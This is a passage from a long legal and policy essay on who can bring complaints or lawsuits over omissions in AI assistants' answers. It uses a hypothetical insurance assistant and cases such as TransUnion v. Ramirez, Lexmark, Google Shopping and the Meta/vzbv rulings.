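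The CMA would be a better place to complain if assistants were leaving out cheaper flights, hotels and broadband deals as well as insurance. It took the loyalty-penalty complaint even though the FCA and Ofcom regulated the markets involved, because all five had the same problem. Since April 2025 it has also been able to fine companies directly for breaking consumer law. It asked for the power to impose fines in 2018, when it had to go to court if a company wouldn't cooperate.

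The charity should choose carefully where to file, because if it sends the same evidence to Ofcom and the FCA, Ofcom may reject whatever the FCA is already considering. Which? worried that this rule could let Ofcom dismiss a serious complaint because another regulator was investigating a side issue. It asked Ofcom to use the rule only when there was no public interest in Ofcom considering the matter too. Ofcom said it would decide case by case whether a complaint duplicated another. An organisation whose complaint is rejected can resubmit it once the other regulator has finished, but may need to update its evidence by then.

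### What a right to an answer is worth

A regulator that has to respond to a super-complaint does not have to act on it. The CMA met its deadline for the loyalty penalty, but savers got no new rule, and insurance customers waited three more years for theirs. The CMA had wanted urgent action from the other regulators, but Credit Connect's *CMA extends loyalty penalty deadline to ensure effective action* (2020) reported in January 2020 that the CMA had given them another six months. The FCA later dropped its savings proposal because of the pandemic and because low interest rates had narrowed the gap between new and old customers. That may well have been sensible, but it shows that a super-complaint can succeed in every formal respect and change nothing for some of the people it concerns.

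Delay could be a bigger problem with AI assistants. Ofcom says it is unlikely to finish any enforcement action within the 90 days, because it must give the company a chance to respond to its findings. Meanwhile the company could change its model several times, so the final decision might concern a product that no longer exists. The decision could still lead to a penalty, but homeowners using the new version would need someone to repeat the test on it.

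The duty to respond makes it harder for a regulator to ignore a problem quietly. If Ofcom decides to do nothing, it has to explain why in public, and journalists and politicians can challenge its reasons. The organisation that complained can't appeal under the online safety rules, but it can complain about the procedure.

Evidence is expensive to gather, and Ofcom cannot lower the standard for a small charity. Even if software collects the answers, the charity needs people who know the insurance market, and probably a trial with real homeowners. Some civil society groups therefore asked Ofcom to commit to using its powers to get companies' data when a credible claim lacks evidence from inside the company. Ofcom has promised only a proportionate approach. A firmer commitment would matter a good deal for complaints about omissions, because the company usually holds the best evidence.

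The choice of who may complain can also keep out critics. A minister who designates organisations could leave out one that has embarrassed the government, without having to give a reason. Open criteria reduce this risk, but under Ofcom's rules a long-established group with funding from technology companies could qualify while a new and fully independent group could not. Some control over entry is still reasonable, because if anyone could demand a reasoned answer within 90 days, companies could file weak complaints about their rivals and regulators would have less time for strong ones.

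Extending super-complaints to AI would require little new law for products and services, because the CMA's system already covers all consumer markets. The gap is in omissions that cause non-financial harm. If an assistant summarising a medicine leaflet left out a dangerous interaction, the resulting injury would count as harm under the Online Safety Act, but a health charity could use the Act only if it covered the assistant. A super-complaint system for AI could cover any assistant, whether or not it searches the web. It could also accept complaints from organisations with expertise in the subject of the answers, such as medicine or insurance, instead of requiring a record in online safety.

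The fourth insurer still couldn't make the complaint itself, because it represents its own business and not the assistant's users. It could, however, supply prices, dates and proof that it pays no commission.

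## Who besides the user may bring a case

The fourth insurer can't make a super-complaint, but it might be able to sue the company behind the assistant. It would first need standing, the legal right to bring a particular case. Courts usually ask claimants to show that the defendant harmed them personally. The homeowner can't do that while she believes her list is complete, so someone else will probably have to sue over an unnoticed omission.

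### What the user would have to prove

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered the claims of a large group of people who may not have known that anything had gone wrong. TransUnion, which keeps credit records on American consumers, sold businesses an extra check that compared a customer's name with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The check used only first and last names, so it produced many false matches. In February 2011 a car salesman refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car, saying he was on a "terrorist list". Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 others, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million in total.

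In TransUnion v. Ramirez, the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that most of the people suing over misleading alerts in their credit files could not do so in federal court. TransUnion had sent reports with the alerts to businesses for 1,853 of them, and those people could sue over the alerts. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files but couldn't prove that anyone outside TransUnion had seen it. The Court compared this to writing an insulting letter and leaving it in a desk drawer. It also found no evidence that these people knew about the alerts, and remarked that many would first learn of their "injury" when a cheque arrived.

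Part of the case concerned an omission. When Ramirez asked for his credit file, TransUnion sent a copy that left out the alert, then told him about the alert in a separate letter. Other members of the group received similar mailings. The Court rejected every claim about the mailings except Ramirez's, because nobody had shown that any of the others had opened theirs. It added that missing information can't support a federal case if it had no adverse effects.

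The homeowner is better placed than the 6,332 in one respect, because she overpaid and the Court treats lost money as one of the clearest kinds of harm. If a watchdog told her about the fourth policy, she could probably show an injury. She couldn't sue under the FTC Act, which only the government can enforce, but most states have consumer laws that let individuals sue. State courts also set their own rules on standing, and some are more generous than the federal courts.

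A lawyer might prefer to sue for all 200,000 users at once, since a £50 claim isn't worth bringing alone. But in federal court, everyone who receives damages must have suffered harm. In the consumer charity's imagined super-complaint, about 63,000 users lost money, and the other 137,000 either saw the policy or would have bought a different one anyway. The company would surely point out that nobody recorded which users lost money.

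The Court's reason for the rule is that private claimants don't answer to the public. If people could sue without having been harmed, Congress could let almost anyone sue almost any company, and lawyers would decide how strictly to enforce the law. The Court thinks that choice belongs to the executive branch. This is reasonable for violations that officials hear about, but it leaves a gap when neither officials nor victims know that anything happened.

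### Competitors and omitted parties

The fourth insurer has lost business, so it has its own injury. In the United States, its most promising route is the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising. The Supreme Court settled who may sue under the Act for false advertising in *Lexmark Int'l, Inc. v. Static Control* (2014).

Lexmark, which makes printers and toner cartridges, put a chip in some cartridges that disabled them once they were empty, unless Lexmark replaced the chip. Static Control, which made parts for companies that refill cartridges, developed a chip that mimicked Lexmark's. Lexmark sued for copyright infringement, and Static Control countersued, claiming that Lexmark's misleading advertising had cost it sales and damaged its reputation (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, summary of *Lexmark Int'l, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc*).

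Static Control sold parts rather than cartridges, so it didn't compete directly in the market for refills, but the Court unanimously let it sue. *We all stand* (Tushnet, 2014) quotes the new standard, under which a claimant must prove "an injury to a commercial interest in sales or business reputation" that the defendant's misrepresentations proximately caused. Proximate cause means a fairly direct link, and the usual example is a customer who takes her business elsewhere because an advertisement deceived her.

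Consumers can't meet this standard, because they have no sales or business reputation to lose. Kelley Drye's *Supreme Court Clarifies Standing For Lanham Act False Advertising* points out that a business can't meet it either if a supplier tricked it into buying an inferior product. Congress wrote the Act to protect companies from unfair competition, and other laws protect buyers. So the homeowner whom the assistant misled can't sue under the Act, but the insurer can, even though the assistant never misled it. When users don't notice an omission, the Act therefore gives the right to sue to a party that can notice it.

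The insurer would still need to show more than that its name was missing, because the Act covers false or misleading statements of fact in commercial advertising or promotion, and courts have generally refused to treat silence alone as a violation. They are more willing to act against a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. If the assistant wrote "These are the best policies for flood-prone streets" without considering the fourth insurer, that insurer would have a statement to challenge. If it wrote "Here are three policies", the insurer would probably have to rely on what the company says elsewhere, such as a promise on its home page to search the whole market.

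A case about vitamin supplements is closer to the insurance example. NutriSearch published a guide to supplements and presented its ratings as independent. Ariix, a supplement company, claimed that NutriSearch had a hidden financial arrangement with a rival and had refused Ariix a top certification it had earned. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the case continue. The judges thought that the ratings were opinions, which the Act doesn't cover, but that false claims about the guide's independence and certification process could support a lawsuit. They also thought the guide might count as commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less strongly. By the same reasoning, the fourth insurer could have a case if its rivals' commissions shaped a list that the company described as impartial. Its case would be much weaker if the company had made no such claim.

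European law starts from a broader rule. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers misleading omissions as well as false statements. Article 11, which appears in a judgment reproduced in Pirc Musar's *Consumers rights organizations and GDPR* (2022), requires member states to let people and organisations with a legitimate interest, "including competitors", act against unfair practices. Each state can choose whether they do so in court, through an authority or both. Since 2022, the directive has also banned search results that don't clearly disclose payments for a higher ranking. In Germany, where competitors can go to court, the fourth insurer might therefore have a fairly simple case if the court treats the assistant's list as search results and the insurer as a competitor. In the UK, it would generally have to persuade a regulator to act.

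### The Google Shopping case

The best example of a competitor exposing something users couldn't see comes from web search. Foundem, a small British price-comparison site, found in 2006 that it had almost disappeared from Google's results. It complained to the European Commission in 2009, and other companies followed.

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion under competition law. It found that Google had placed its own shopping service at or near the top of its results, while its algorithms demoted rival comparison sites. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on the fourth page, and few shoppers look that far. The ten results on the first page received about 95% of clicks. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in September 2024.

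A shopper who searched for a camera would have seen a page of working links to real shops, but the demoted sites could see their traffic fall. For some rivals, the Commission found sudden drops of 85% in the UK and up to 92% in Germany. The Commission learned where to look from competitors' complaints, then used its own powers to gather evidence. That evidence included data covering around 1.7 billion searches, so the Commission didn't have to rely on the competitors' word for the cause.

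The fourth insurer couldn't easily copy Foundem's case against Google. That case depended on Google's dominance in general search, and a company with 200,000 users is unlikely to dominate any market. An insurer also has no statistics on how often an assistant used to mention it, unless it has been testing the assistant regularly. Foundem also waited almost eight years for a decision and another seven for the appeals to end.

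### Publishers and AI search answers

In 2026 the UK adopted rules that may spare other businesses some of that wait. The CMA had given Google a special legal status because of its power in search, which lets the CMA set rules for its conduct. Publishers told the CMA that Google might raise or lower their rankings for unfair reasons and gave them no effective way to complain. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* sets out a "fair ranking" requirement that comes into force in December 2026.

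The requirement covers AI Overviews, the summaries Google writes above its links, and AI Mode, its conversational search. A publisher is anyone who makes content available on the web, so an insurer with a website counts. When Google ranks or presents unpaid results, it may not take into account whether a publisher:

- advertises on Google
- has any other commercial arrangement with Google
- has refused to let Google use its content in AI features or other services
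- has exercised its legal rights against Google.

If the homeowner had put her question to AI Mode, the requirement would have barred Google from leaving out the fourth insurer for not buying advertisements. But the requirement doesn't apply to paid results, so if the three listed insurers had paid for their places, the fourth would have had to rely on other laws. Several businesses asked the CMA to cover paid content as well, partly because paid and unpaid results are becoming harder to tell apart. The CMA said it had seen no new evidence that justified this.

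Google must also give publishers ways to raise concerns, but each one has a limited purpose:

| What happened | What Google must provide |
|---|---|
| A significant change to ranking harms a UK market in an unintended way | A process for giving feedback |
| Google took manual action against a publisher, for example over spam | A substantive answer to a request for reconsideration |
| Google manually excluded a publisher from its search index | An alternative way to settle the dispute |

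If at least 50 different publishers respond to the same change within 30 business days, Google has to send the details to the CMA. The original proposal went further and would have required Google to publish a report if complaints suggested that one of its policies was harming a market. Google objected that it might have to log every complaint about any ranking change, and that judging effects on markets was the regulator's job. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), which explains the final decision, accepts the second point and narrows the process. It also excludes feedback that concerns only one publisher's position relative to another's.

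That exclusion keeps out many routine complaints, but it could also keep out the fourth insurer's. If AI Mode never mentions the insurer, but Google has announced no change and no employee has acted against it, none of the three processes applies. The threshold of 50 is also hard to meet, because the example has only 40 policies. Even if each policy came from a different insurer and every insurer complained, Google would have to report the problem only if businesses in other markets complained about the same change.

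The insurer can still write to the CMA, which can demand information from Google even if the threshold isn't met. The 2024 Act also lets people sue for losses caused by a breach of these requirements. To win, the insurer would have to show that Google considered something it shouldn't have, and Google holds the evidence.

The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gives publishers control over how Google uses their search content in generative AI. Google may not lower a publisher's ranking for using these controls. But a newspaper may be missing from AI answers because it chose to withhold its articles. A reader who gets a one-sided summary can't tell whether Google ignored the newspaper or the newspaper opted out.

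Much of the litigation elsewhere concerns the use of publishers' work rather than its omission. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google in the United States in September 2025, claiming that AI Overviews use its journalism and take away its readers. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into how Google uses publishers' content for AI. A publisher can take a screenshot of an answer that uses its work, but to show an omission it has to ask the right questions and then explain why its work should have appeared.

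### Associations that need no named victim

In Europe, consumer associations can sue over some violations without finding anyone who was harmed. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in two rulings on a dispute between Meta and vzbv, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations.

Facebook's German site had an "App-Zentrum", where people could play free games made by other companies. By using some of the games, a player let them collect personal data and post information such as scores in the player's name. In 2012 vzbv sued, arguing that Facebook hadn't obtained valid consent. No player had asked it to sue, and it didn't claim that any particular player's rights had been violated. It won in two courts. Germany's highest civil court agreed that Facebook had broken the law, but doubted whether vzbv could still sue once the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, came into force.

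In April 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an association could sue a company over its use of data without a mandate from the people affected. Article 80(2) of the GDPR says member states may let certain non-profit organisations do this. The judges said such an organisation doesn't have to identify anyone in advance, and that describing a category of people may be enough. It also doesn't have to prove actual harm, as long as the company's use of data is liable to affect people's rights. The Court reasoned that these lawsuits can prevent many violations, which they couldn't do if an association had to wait for an individual victim.

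The German court then sent a second question, which is closer to the subject of omissions. Part of Meta's alleged fault was failing to tell players clearly why their data would be collected and who would receive it. Article 80(2) covers rights infringed "as a result of the processing" of data, but a company has to provide this information before processing starts. In July 2024 the Court ruled that associations can sue over such a failure. Taylor Wessing (2024) summarises the ruling as saying that a breach of the duty to inform is sufficient. The ruling itself, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Meta Platforms Ireland (Action représentative)* (2024), also requires that the processing not be purely hypothetical.

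This approach would remove the homeowner's hardest problem with the insurance assistant. A German association could collect 200 answers, show that the company doesn't disclose its commissions, and ask a court to order it to stop. Neither the homeowner nor the fourth insurer would need to take part. The two rulings concern personal data, but the EU's newer directive on representative actions also covers unfair commercial practices. Under the directive, an association that asks only for an order to stop doesn't have to prove that consumers lost money or that the company acted deliberately.

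The association must point to a legal duty that the company has broken. In the Meta case, the GDPR specified what players had to be told, and the rule on paid rankings does something similar for commissions. No rule lists the policies that an insurance answer must mention, so an association would find it easier to challenge a hidden commission than a missing policy.

Compensation is harder to obtain than an order. Under the GDPR, an association can't claim it for people who haven't authorised the claim. The directive on representative actions lets each country decide whether consumers must join a claim or are included unless they opt out. Germany requires them to join, so the homeowner would have to hear about the case and recognise that it concerned her. The Meta case also took more than twelve years from the start of the lawsuit until Germany's highest civil court ruled for vzbv in March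 2025.

American federal courts are much stricter. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged decisions by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that had made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. The associations argued that the decisions had harmed them because they had spent money on their own studies of the drug's risks and on informing the public. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument, holding that an organisation can't acquire standing by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions.

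The ruling could easily block a watchdog that spends $100,000 testing insurance assistants and then sues to recover the cost. An American membership organisation can still sue for its members, but it normally has to identify at least one who was harmed, which a German association does not. An organisation with a large membership could find that person by testing the assistant and then asking its members whether they had used it. Someone like the homeowner might come forward, compare her old list with the test results and discover what she had lost.

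### Testers

Someone who asks a question only to check the answer may also have standing. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a company that ran apartment complexes near Richmond, Virginia, told Sylvia Coleman, a black tester, that it had no vacancies, but told a white tester that apartments were available. Coleman did not intend to rent one. The Supreme Court still let her sue. The Fair Housing Act forbids falsely telling "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable, so Coleman had a legal right to truthful information, which the company had violated. The white tester had been told the truth, so he couldn't sue on this ground.

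Coleman heard a false statement. It is less clear whether a tester can bring a case when an agent mentions two apartments and omits a third, which was the more common kind of discrimination in the housing study by Turner and colleagues. Federal housing regulations help because they also forbid limiting information about suitable homes, "by word or conduct", for a discriminatory reason. A tester who asks what is available and hears about only two apartments can argue that the agent implied there were no others.

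No comparable law gives everyone who asks an assistant about insurance a right to a full answer. A tester could object if the company broke a specific duty to disclose something, but even that might not be enough. Deborah Laufer, who uses a wheelchair, sued hundreds of hotels she had no plans to stay at, because their websites lacked the accessibility information that federal rules require. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether she could sue. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023) but dismissed the case without answering it, because she had by then dropped her claims. Justice Thomas would have ruled against her. He thought Coleman had a right to the information itself, whereas the law Laufer relied on protected people from discrimination and gave her no such right.

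After *TransUnion*, a tester who only received an incomplete list has weak grounds to sue, since she bought nothing and lost nothing. A legislature could strengthen them by copying the language of the Fair Housing Act. For example, the law could give anyone who asks for a comparison the right to know which providers the service excludes for not paying. A false or missing answer would then violate the tester's own right, though a federal court might still ask what harm it did her.

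The District of Columbia's consumer law lets individuals sue over products and services they obtained to test them, and lets non-profit organisations do the same on behalf of the general public. The District's own courts aren't bound by the federal rules on standing. Someone who tested an AI insurance assistant there might therefore be able to sue over a misleading omission without pretending to be a customer.

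### People who cannot know whether they were affected

Victims of secret surveillance have a similar problem to the homeowner's, because they can't notice a well-run wiretap. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers complained to the European Court of Human Rights about a law that allowed the state to monitor post and telephone calls without always telling people afterwards. They couldn't show that anyone had monitored them. The court heard the case anyway, because otherwise the secrecy of the measures would have put them beyond challenge. The lawyers lost because the court found that the German system had adequate safeguards.

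The court made its rule more precise in *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Roman Zakharov, a journalist, objected to a system that gave the Russian security service direct access to mobile phone networks. The court asked whether the law could affect him and whether he had an effective way to challenge surveillance in Russia. The law affected everyone with a phone, and he had no effective remedy, so he didn't need evidence that anyone had listened to his calls. If he had had one, he would have had to show that something about his situation put him at risk. This time the court found a violation.

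The US Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law on monitoring foreigners abroad, because they often spoke to people the government was likely to target. Some had paid to travel and meet their contacts in person. The Court held, by five votes to four, that future harm must be "certainly impending", and that people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a harm they only fear. The Court also said that it would not let these claimants sue just because otherwise nobody might be able to.

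Human rights cases are brought against states, so *Zakharov* gives the homeowner no claim against an insurance service. But its two questions would work well in a consumer law. The first is whether the practice could have affected her. If the service excludes insurers that pay no commission, it could have affected every user. The second is whether she has another effective remedy, and she has none if only the company knows why a policy is missing. A court that answered both questions this way could let her ask for the commission agreements before she had proof of any loss.

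Proving the loss afterwards would still be difficult, even with all the company's records. In the earlier example, an assistant would name an insurer in 70 of 100 answers if it ignored commissions, so 30 of every 100 users would have missed the policy anyway. In a civil case, a claimant usually has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true:

| Answers naming the insurer, per 100 | Users who miss the policy | Users who miss it because of commissions | Chance that commissions affected a user who missed it |
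|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 35 | 5 | 14% |
| 40 | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| 30 | 70 | 40 | 57% |

If the policy appears in 65 or 40 of every 100 answers, no user could win on these figures alone, because the chance that the commissions made her miss it is at most 50%. If it appears in only 30, everyone who missed it could win, including the 30 in every 70 whom the commissions didn't affect. A company that steers users moderately would therefore owe nothing, even though at 65 answers in 100, a service with 200,000 users would have steered 10,000 of them away from the policy.

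A court could avoid this by awarding each user a share of the loss. If everyone who sees the policy buys it and saves £50, and 65 answers in 100 include it, then 70,000 users missed it. Each would receive a seventh of £50, or about £7. The total would be £500,000, the amount the 10,000 affected users lost. Nobody would sue for £7, so an association or a regulator would have to bring the claim.

### Lawsuits as a business tactic

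Rivals sue to win customers, not to protect the homeowner. The fourth insurer would be just as happy to take customers from a better policy. A large insurer could threaten a small comparison service with a lawsuit the service can't afford to defend, and get a place on the list that its product doesn't deserve. Google's objections to the CMA's draft were also self-interested, but every ranking does disappoint somebody, and a company can't hold a hearing for everyone who is disappointed.

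A competitor's complaint can be true even if its motive is selfish. When Foundem, a competitor of Google's, complained about it, the European Commission tested the complaint against Google's own data. Competitors also pay for their own investigations, which most people who lost £50 would never do.

The outcome of these cases may matter more than the motive for bringing them. The insurance service could settle by adding the fourth insurer to its list, or the insurer could agree to start paying commission. Either would satisfy the insurer, but other insurers that pay no commission would still be missing, and users still wouldn't know about the arrangement. An association has less reason to accept such a deal, because it gains nothing from one insurer's place on the list.

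Testers can also abuse a right to sue. Before the Supreme Court dismissed Laufer's case, a federal court in Maryland suspended one of her former lawyers for lying in fee claims and in settlement negotiations with hotels. A lawyer needs only minutes to find that a website lacks a required sentence, and many small businesses will pay to settle. Lawyers could automate the same kind of search for omissions in AI answers.

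The other worry is that companies will protect themselves with longer and more cautious answers. Suppose a service lists three of 40 policies, each of the 37 omitted insurers has a 1% chance of suing in any year, and a lawsuit costs £50,000 to defend. The service would expect to spend 37 × 0.01 × £50,000, or £18,500 a year, defending its short list. It could avoid this by listing all 40 policies, which would be useless to someone who wanted help choosing. It could also stop discussing insurance, or begin every answer with a paragraph about its limitations. ICLE warns that broad deception rules could leave consumers with less information. This warning applies at least as strongly to private lawsuits, because a company can't ask 37 insurers in advance what would satisfy them.

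The effect of letting others bring a case depends on which omissions a court can punish. If it can punish any omission, the company has a strong reason to list everything. If it can punish only omissions influenced by an undisclosed payment, a short list is safe as long as the company chose it honestly or disclosed the payment. The second rule misses omissions caused by bugs and careless data, but it gives companies much less reason to pad their answers.

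Lawmakers can also screen cases before they become expensive:

| Filter | Cases it should keep out | Good cases it may also keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the omission matters to buyers | Those of insurers that few people would choose | Those of small insurers that can't afford the research |
| Making the loser pay the winner's legal costs | Speculative claims and threats | Those of charities with strong but uncertain evidence |
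| Requiring a regulator's approval | Disputes about one company's rank | Those that affect only a few businesses |

Proof of materiality is the best of these for omissions, because it tests whether the omission affected users' choices, which is what the case should be about. An insurer could repeat the charity's trial with its own policy, and if only one homeowner in 100 chose it, the case should end. In the example above, if two of the 37 omitted insurers could pass this test, the expected cost would fall from £18,500 to £1,000. The results would also help the company decide what belongs on the list. A trial costs far less than a long lawsuit, and an association could run one for several small insurers.

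Cost rules are cruder. In England the loser usually pays most of the winner's costs, which discourages weak claims but also deters claimants with little money. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, and a court can make the loser pay in a Lanham Act case only if the case is exceptional. Germany has a narrower rule for missing information, introduced after some businesses and lawyers sent rivals warning letters about small gaps on their websites and charged them for the letters. Since December 2020, competitors can't recover the cost of a warning about legally required information missing from a website, which removes the profit from trivial complaints. They can still object to the omission, and serious complaints can still go to court.

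A regulator can combine many complaints and demand records that a private claimant couldn't easily get. But if it has to approve every case, its workload and priorities limit everyone else, and complainants may wait a long time, as Foundem did. It would be better to let competitors seek a court order to stop the practice, and leave large penalties to the regulator. A competitor that can't win damages has less reason to bring a weak case, although it could still use the cost of defending one as a threat.

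### Omissions with no competitor

Many omissions cost no business any sales. When a summary of a medicine leaflet leaves out a dangerous interaction, for example, the manufacturer loses nothing and may even sell more. Lexmark's rule on commercial injury and the CMA's duties to publishers do not help in these cases, which include some of the most serious harms.

A patient who falls ill has a physical injury, which the Supreme Court in *TransUnion* treats as one of the two most obvious kinds of harm. From December 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules will make it easier to claim compensation for injuries from defective software, including AI. A court will be able to order a company to disclose evidence, and in some difficult cases it can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury. But the patient first has to suspect the summary, and she and her doctor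 may instead blame the medicine, her age or bad luck.

An association could act earlier if the law it relies on covers the omission. The EU's consumer directive concerns commercial practices and decisions about buying or using products, so it might not cover a free summary that a patient requested after buying the medicine. A health charity would have a clearer case if lawmakers required medical assistants to pass on serious warnings from official leaflets. The charity could then check an assistant's answers against the warnings in the leaflet, without waiting for somebody to fall ill.
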